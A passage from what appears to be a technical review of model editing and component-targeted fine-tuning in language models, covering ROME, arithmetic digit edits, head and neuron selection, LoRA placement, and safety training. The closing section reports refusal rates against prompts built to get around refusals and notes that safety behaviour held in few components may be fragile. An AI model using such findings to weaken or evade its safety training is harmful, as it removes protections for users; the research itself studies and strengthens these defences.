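The tracing effect was a poor predictor of the rewrite score. At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

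These percentages exaggerate the case a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's poor results. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are therefore more convincing. They used four editing methods and also tried erasing and strengthening facts, tasks for which the storage location should matter more. In these experiments the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they edited the model to answer correctly despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same situation as tracing.

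One possible reply is that Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could hold a fact, and that an edit in one can override what the others add to the residual stream. On this view, both tracing and ROME can work as intended. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. But a successful edit to a layer does not show that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues tested only short English statements, in models of up to 6 billion weights, so other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

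A later paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025), strengthens the objection. It develops a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one case where the evidence for a location had seemed strong, the best edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited part contains the behaviour.

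Researchers can test layers directly instead of relying on a trace. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) does this, citing the result of Hase and colleagues as a reason. It applies ROME at different layers to three kinds of weight matrix in Mamba-2.8B, which has no attention, and to $W_{\text{down}}$ in Pythia-2.8B.

### Changing one digit of a sum

Editing a feature is easier to check because the researcher can predict exactly what the model should output. Yan edited features that Llama-3-8B uses for three-digit addition. The prompts looked like "Calculate: 306+117 =", and each answer was a single token from 200 to 999.

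The edits rely on there being a layer after which the last token no longer needs information from the other tokens. Yan states that removing attention from layer 17 onward leaves addition intact, but the results table shows that attention is still needed in layer 17. On problems the model originally got right, accuracy is about 0% without attention in layers 17 to 32 and at least 99.9% without it in layers 18 to 32. The table is probably correct, because Yan's layer 17 apparently contains the head that delivers the first number.

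To edit the tens digit, Yan looked for directions that represent its value in the last token's vector, from layer 17 on. For the value 5 in answers whose hundreds digit is 4, the direction is

$$u_{5} \propto \mathbb{E}[\,h \mid \text{4 hundreds, tens digit } 5\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h \mid \text{4 hundreds, other tens digit}\,]$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the last token and $u_5$ has length 1. Changing 423 to 453 then means removing the old digit and adding the new one:

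$$h' = h - \beta\,u_{2} + \alpha\,u_{5}$$

The remaining layers run normally. Yan chose the strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small set of examples, then kept them fixed. An edit counted as successful only if the model's answer was exactly 453, so an edit that also changed the hundreds or units digit failed.

The directions depend on the neighbouring digit. Yan's tens-digit direction, learned from answers in the 400s, mostly failed on answers with another hundreds digit, and the failures increased with the size of the change. The same happened with the units digit when the tens in the problem differed. This dependence grows through the layers. Yan also computed directions for the sum of the two units digits. The average similarity between directions for the same sum but different tens fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28 (1 means identical).

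A rotation corrects most of the mismatch. Yan placed the directions for all values of a digit in a small subspace and found the rotation that best matches one context's directions to another's. After this rotation, the average similarity was at least 0.99 in every layer from 17 to 28. Rotated directions worked nearly as well for editing as directions learned in the right context. Random rotations and rotations meant for a different context didn't help.

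This result shows that the digits keep roughly the same arrangement relative to each other while the whole arrangement rotates. Fitting the rotation doesn't save engineers any work, because it requires directions from the new context, which they could use directly for the edit.

Yan also applied the edits to three rewordings of the prompt. Two gave results close to the original and one gave much worse results, which Yan doesn't explain. The study covers only one model and one-token answers. It also doesn't establish how much of the calculation remains after the edit or which MLP blocks write the digits. An edit around layer 25 may only overwrite an answer the model has already computed.

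### Boosting arithmetic neurons in GPT-2

Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, tried a cruder change, aiming to improve a skill rather than alter one value. They found MLP neurons more active on arithmetic problems than on simple descriptive sentences, then multiplied those neurons' outputs while the model ran, without changing its weights. They tested 12 tasks in maths, poetry, coding and logic, mostly in GPT-2 Medium, trying 2,016 combinations of layer, number of neurons and amplification strength for each task.

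Layer 8 of 24 worked best for arithmetic and layer 21 for poetry. The method helped most where the model gave the right answer a low probability, but the gains are relative. The original probabilities for arithmetic were between 0.003 and 0.026. Even the largest gain on any low-probability task, 70.3%, would raise 0.026 only to 0.044, so the model would still nearly always get the sum wrong.

Amplifying the neurons for one ability can weaken another. When Akhtar and colleagues multiplied the outputs of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5, poetry fluency fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Boosting poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. They attribute the difference to depth, since a change in layer 8 affects every later layer, including layer 21, while a change in layer 21 comes too late to affect the arithmetic in layer 8.

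The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Akhtar and colleagues don't define poetry fluency or report what happens when they boost 15 random neurons in layer 8. Any strong disturbance at that depth might harm poetry, even if the neurons have nothing to do with arithmetic. Elsewhere in the paper, they state that the layer 8 intervention has almost no effect on poetry, which contradicts the 8 to 12 point effect.

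### What makes an edit precise

A precise edit produces the intended change, in all the situations where it should apply, and changes nothing else. For facts, Hase and colleagues measure the last requirement with a neighbourhood score. After an edit that places a university in Madrid in Sweden, they ask about a similar subject that is also in Spain:

$$\text{neighbourhood} = 1 - \frac{|p'(\text{Sweden}) - p(\text{Sweden})|}{0.5 + |p(\text{Sweden}) - 0.5|}$$

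If the probability of "Sweden" for this other subject rose from 0.01 to 0.30 (invented numbers), the score would be 0.71, where 1 means no change. Yan also checks for unwanted changes in sums by requiring the other digits to stay the same, and Akhtar and colleagues check for them with their poetry test.

Yan's edit is the more precise of the two for three reasons. It changes one vector at one position, after the model has gathered the relevant information, while the arithmetic neurons in GPT-2 feed into 15 further layers. It also replaces one value with another, whereas multiplying a neuron's output strengthens everything the neuron contributes, including anything unrelated to arithmetic. Yan also found each direction by comparing sums that differ in the digit of interest but share its context. Akhtar and colleagues compared arithmetic with plain sentences, so they may have picked up neurons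 that respond to questions or to digits in general.

However, Yan checked only addition. The edit cannot affect poetry because Yan applies it only while the model is solving a sum. But a permanent edit to the weights, by ROME's formula, affects every input that produces similar neuron activations. This could be a serious obstacle to editing arithmetic, because Llama-3.1-8B also uses the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found to answer calendar questions. A permanent change to how those neurons add would probably change the model's calendar answers too.

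## Tuning only the components that matter

An edit like ROME's requires someone to choose the new value in advance. Nobody can do that for a broad skill such as arithmetic, but an engineer can find the components a task uses, train only those on examples and freeze the rest. Ideally the model improves as much as it would from ordinary fine-tuning, with less damage to its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues call this method targeted optimisation in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. They include a milder version that trains the whole model but gives the chosen weights a higher learning rate.

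As with pruning, a fair test compares the chosen components with an equal number of random ones trained in the same way, and includes tasks that the training didn't target. This is because training only a few weights might protect a model's other abilities whichever weights they are, as it did when researchers fine-tuned translation heads in Llama-2-7B.

### Training the heads that matter for sums

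Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, located the parts of Llama 2 models that do arithmetic and then trained those parts. To find them, they paired prompts such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with corrupted ones such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They used path patching at the last token, freezing the other heads but letting the MLP blocks recompute their outputs, and measured how much the right answer's logit changed.

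In Llama-2-7B, fewer than 5% of heads changed that logit by more than 5%, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Some attend to the numbers and others to the operator. MLP blocks up to layer 16 had almost no effect, while later ones changed the logit by around 10%. This is the familiar order, in which heads deliver the inputs and MLP blocks then do the calculation. Both prompts contain the same numbers, so the test can miss a head that delivers a number regardless of the task.

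Mean-ablating the key heads lowered accuracy on arithmetic by about 70%, compared with at most about 2% for random heads. The model's score on humanities questions hardly changed, going from 42.9% to 42.6%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on GSM8K word problems, six of the top ten heads were the same. Removing the other four lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 26% but on bare arithmetic by only 2%. These four attend mainly to text, such as "GB" in a question about storage, so they probably help the model read the problem.

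Zhang and colleagues then trained the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 1% of the model's weights, on the combined training data of four maths tests. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, in percent. The last two tests measure general knowledge and question answering.

| Test | Before | All weights trained | 32 heads trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
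| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| CSQA | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 |

The scores are now dated, since newer models of about the same size solve more than 90% of GSM8K problems. The comparison still matters because training 32 heads improved maths about as much as full training did, without the losses that full training caused on general tests. The 13B model showed the same pattern.

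However, Zhang and colleagues used random heads as a control only when they removed heads, not when they trained them, so we don't know how much the model would have improved if they had trained 32 random heads. A second experiment suggests that full training may also have been a weak baseline.

| Trained in Llama-2-7B | Weights trained | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 heads | 0.07 billion | 27.4 | 46.4 |
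| 64 heads | 0.13 billion | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| 32 heads and 3 MLP blocks | 0.47 billion | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| 32 heads and all MLP blocks | 4.4 billion | 29.2 | 43.9 |
| Everything | 6.7 billion | 24.6 | 40.5 |

Training two thirds of the model gave better results on both tests than training all of it. Either training the remaining weights hurts performance, or the training settings were better suited to partial training.

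Adding more heads didn't help with sums, while adding MLP blocks helped a little but reduced general knowledge somewhat. The pattern was the same in the translation study, which used the same model, so the table also doesn't support a contrast between arithmetic and translation.

### Choosing heads by how far training moved them

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ALPS*, choose heads without running the model on any task. The title promises "efficient alignment", but here the word means fitting a model to a job such as following instructions, solving maths problems or writing code. Chen and colleagues don't test safety. "Pruning", which is also in the title, is misleading too, because the method removes nothing. It works as follows:

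1. Take a base model and a version of it that someone has already tuned for the task.
2. For each head $h$ in both models, multiply three of its weight matrices: $M_h = W_Q W_K^{\top} W_V$.
3. Turn each product into a probability distribution and measure the distance between the two models' distributions:

$$s_h = D\big(\text{softmax}(M_h^{\text{base}}),\ \text{softmax}(M_h^{\text{tuned}})\big)$$

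4. Select the 10% of heads with the highest scores.
5. Fine-tune the base model on the task, with the query, key and value matrices of all other heads frozen.

The distance $D$ is the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The score identifies heads that an earlier round of training changed, which may not be the ones the task relies on. The product $M_h$ isn't something a head computes, because it includes the matrices that determine where the head attends but only one of the two that determine what it copies, leaving out $W_O$.

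ALPS also leaves most of the model trainable. It updates only 10% of attention parameters, but it trains the MLP blocks in full. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query, key and value matrices hold about a tenth of all weights, so ALPS freezes roughly 9% of the model.

Chen and colleagues tuned three Llama models separately on general chat, maths and code. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over two general tests, two maths tests and four coding tests. The LoRA version adds trainable matrices to attention and freezes all the original weights, including those in the MLPs.

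| Heads that could train | General | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (full tuning) | 38.2 | 41.8 | 62.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 39.8 | 63.1 |
| Random 10% | 37.9 | 43.0 | 60.4 |
| 10% chosen by ALPS | 39.3 | 43.3 | 63.6 |
| LoRA in attention only | 38.4 | 43.5 | 61.4 |

Across all eight tests, ALPS beats full tuning by 1.3 points in this model and by 1.7 and 2.8 points in the two smaller ones. It beats random heads by one to two points in each model. These margins are small given that each setting has only one score, and they vary by task. In the 8B model, ALPS leads random heads by three points on code but by only 0.3 on maths. Freezing every head did slightly better than full tuning on code, so training the MLPs and the other unfrozen weights was enough to get most of the benefit of the coding data.

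The model can apparently learn maths through training in either attention or the rest of the network. On GSM8K, freezing the heads and training the rest gave 64.1%, and LoRA in attention alone gave 62.9%. On MATH, which has harder problems, attention-only training did much better (24.1% against 15.5%). This doesn't show that attention does the harder maths, since the trained attention still feeds the MLPs.

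The choice of distance measure matters a lot. With plain Euclidean distance, which measures how far the matrices moved, the average for the 8B model was 50.3, about the same as for random heads (50.4). With cosine similarity it was 43.8, well below the 49.8 from training no heads. So the heads that changed most aren't necessarily the best ones to train, and the success of ALPS depends on one particular way of measuring change.

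Chen and colleagues also tested how much general knowledge the models forgot. The 8B model's MMLU accuracy fell from 66.7% to 55.4% with full tuning, to 54.6% with random heads and to 57.9% with ALPS. ALPS therefore prevented less than a quarter of the loss caused by full tuning. They attribute the benefit to the small number of trained heads, but freezing all heads lowered accuracy to 23.0%, about the level of guessing. In the 3B model, freezing all heads preserved slightly more accuracy than full tuning did, so neither result is a reliable guide to how freezing heads affects forgetting.

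On tasks outside the training data, ALPS usually did a little better than full tuning. For example, the 8B model tuned on maths with ALPS solved 35.4% of the problems in one coding test, compared with 30.5% after full tuning. Chen and colleagues didn't include random heads in that comparison, but they did when they reused the selected heads to train on new datasets. ALPS was ahead on average there, although the 8B model did better at maths with random heads (33.0 against 31.3).

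### Training without the localisation step

As a control, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (*Constructive Circuit Amplification*, 2025) trained models with and without restricting the updates to located components, keeping everything else the same.

Their method first looks for the token at which a solution goes wrong. In one problem, a model had written that six girls were absent, "but". If it continued with "the", it reached the right answer, and if it continued with "no", it didn't. Prakash and colleagues collected such forks and searched for heads and MLP neurons that favour the better token. They gave each component a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1, multiplied its output by $1 + m$, and adjusted the masks to minimise

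$$L = -\big(\text{logit}_{\text{better}} - \text{logit}_{\text{worse}}\big) + \lambda \sum m$$

The last term keeps the selection small. They then trained only the selected components, at most 1.6% of the total, to prefer the better token. The table gives accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with changed names and numbers.

| Model | Before | Selected components | Any component | LoRA |
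|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

Tuning only selected components made almost no difference to performance on maths, so the improvement came from the training examples. Finding the right fork did matter. When Prakash and colleagues used the first token at which two solutions differed, the 9B model with selected components reached only 84.8%.

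The restriction could still be justified if it protects other abilities. With the better forks there was little damage to prevent, since neither restricted nor unrestricted training lowered any model's scores on tests of knowledge and truthfulness by more than 0.6 points. With the cruder forks, the restriction helped the two Gemma models. Unrestricted training lowered the 9B model's trivia score by four points, and it lowered the 2B model's scores by 1.3 points on trivia and 1.6 on truthfulness. Restricted training lowered neither model's score on any of these tests by more than 0.7 points.

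The training lasted only 50 steps. Longer training might do more damage elsewhere, and the restriction could then prevent more of it. The training and test problems also came from the same 100 templates, so the maths gains may not carry over fully to new kinds of problem. Prakash and colleagues add that most of the models' mistakes were in the logic, not the sums, so the selected components aren't necessarily the ones that do arithmetic.

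### Where training writes a skill and where it runs

Another way to find out which components matter is to let training change all of them slightly and then undo some of the changes. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 written solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They used the smallest possible form of LoRA, which changes each weight matrix by the product of two vectors:

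$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}$$

The vector $a$ picks out one direction in the input, and $b$ is the direction the adapter adds to the output. Ward and colleagues put such an adapter on every attention and MLP matrix, which increased the model's number of weights by less than 0.03%. The adapters achieved 73 to 90% of the improvement from full training. The researchers then switched off either all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters.

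| Test | Before training | All adapters | Attention adapters off | MLP adapters off | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 59.1% |

Removing the MLP adapters lowered the maths scores far more than removing the attention adapters did. MATH500 is the better evidence because AIME has only 30 problems. On the science questions, the two versions differ by two answers out of 198, so the result may be specific to maths. The MLP adapters also hold about three times as many weights as the attention adapters, because the MLP matrices are larger. All the adapters were trained together, so some may work badly without the others, which would explain how the model fell below its original AIME score.

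Even so, most of what this model learned about maths in training seems to be stored in the MLPs. That doesn't establish which components do the maths, because a changed MLP block may improve what later heads attend to, and a changed head may improve the input to an MLP block. Yu and Ananiadou found the latter in Llama-7B, where LoRA in early attention layers made the MLP neurons for arithmetic more active.

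*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) separates the two questions more directly. The adapters sat only on the query, key and value matrices, so training could change only attention. When the researchers intervened on the output of each attention layer and each MLP block, MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect. A skill can therefore depend largely on components that training didn't change. The MLP share stayed between 57.3% and 59.5% on all four datasets, which included Chinese, English, code and dialogue, so it probably reflects the architecture more than the tasks. It is also fairly close to the 65% that MLP blocks contributed to sentence rewriting in Llama-3-8B.

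Training can also give components new functions. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes heads that follow links between lines of text. In Ouro, a model that runs its layers repeatedly, three heads hardly ever attended back over several links before LoRA training, but did so afterwards. Their scores on a measure of this longer-range attention rose from at most 0.02 to between 0.78 and 1.06. An engineer selecting heads for long-range attention before training would have had no reason to choose these three.

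The same work shows how to check which components a trained skill depends on. In Qwen3-8B tuned with LoRA, removing ten heads that read the previous link lowered accuracy on 16-line chains from 89% to 53%. Removing ten random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 83%. This shows that the trained model needs those heads, but not that training them alone would have taught it the task.

The best component to tune varies across studies. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) used adapters to store the contents of documents. Answers were worst with adapters only in attention, while adapters only in the MLPs did about as well as adapters everywhere. This fits the idea that MLPs store facts. But *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) found that adapters worked best in attention in two hybrid models, even though attention holds a minority of their weights.

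In hybrid models, the margin between attention and MLP adapters can be small. In one set of results for Qwen3.5-0.8B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.7% to 39.8% with adapters in full attention and to 38.3% with adapters in the MLPs. On a sentence-completion test, the MLP adapters scored higher, at 45.9% compared with 39.8%. Successfully training a component therefore doesn't prove that the skill runs there, just as successfully editing part of GPT-J didn't prove that the model stored the fact there.

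### Strengthening safety behaviour

"Alignment" has its other meaning in work that trains models to refuse harmful requests. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, do this by training a small set of MLP neurons. They first record how strongly each neuron responds to harmful and harmless prompts, and train a probe in each layer to tell the two apart. If the probe gives neuron $i$ the weight $w_i$, and the weights in that layer have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they select the neuron when

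$$\frac{w_i - \mu}{\sigma} > 3 \quad\text{and}\quad w_i > 0$$

Next they group neurons that respond to similar prompts. The neurons in each group share one trainable change to their input patterns, so very few weights are trained. The training data pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. After training, they add the changes to the model's weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

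The table shows how often ten models gave harmful answers to 1,000 prompts designed to get around refusals. The training data contained only direct requests, and the LoRA version used the smallest possible adapters. Two AI judges graded the answers separately.

| Training | Weights trained (average) | Harmful answers, first judge | Harmful answers, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.5% | 17.0% |
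| All weights | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |

NeST comes close to the results of full training while training only a tiny fraction as many weights. Its advantage over LoRA is large according to the first judge but almost disappears according to the second. The selected neurons also worked in versions of the models that others had since fine-tuned for fields such as medicine or maths. That fine-tuning had made most of these versions less safe, and retraining the same neuron groups in them lowered the rate of harmful answers from 53.8% to 0.8%.

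Behrouzi and colleagues also tested abilities they hadn't targeted. Average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU. The loss of nearly five points on science questions isn't negligible, though they call these changes minor, and they don't report scores on the same tests after full training or LoRA. The models refused only 0.9% of harmless questions, but those questions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would handle innocent requests that sound dangerous.

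It is also unclear whether NeST needs those particular neurons, because its tests don't include tuning the same number of random neurons. Lowering the selection threshold from 3 to 2, which admits more neurons, cut harmful answers from 1.1% to 0.5%, so neurons with a weaker link to harmful prompts were useful too. The probe selects neurons that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and these might respond to a dangerous topic without contributing to the refusal.

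Other results suggest that MLPs are at least a convenient place to train this behaviour. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that adapters in the MLPs alone give about the same balance between safety and reasoning as adapters in both the MLPs and attention. It leaves testing adapters only in attention to future work. *NeuronTune* (2025) adjusts the activations of two sets of neurons, one important for safety and one for useful answers, to balance safety and usefulness.

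Concentrating safety training in a few components may be risky, because safety behaviour that depends on only a few components can be fragile. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) instead trains the model to spread the behaviour over many attention heads, by applying dropout to whole heads during training. It reports better robustness without a loss of general ability. This doesn't directly conflict with NeST, which trains MLP neurons. But NeST's tests cover only attackers who are limited to sending prompts, so they don't show whether the behaviour it strengthens would survive changes to the model itself.
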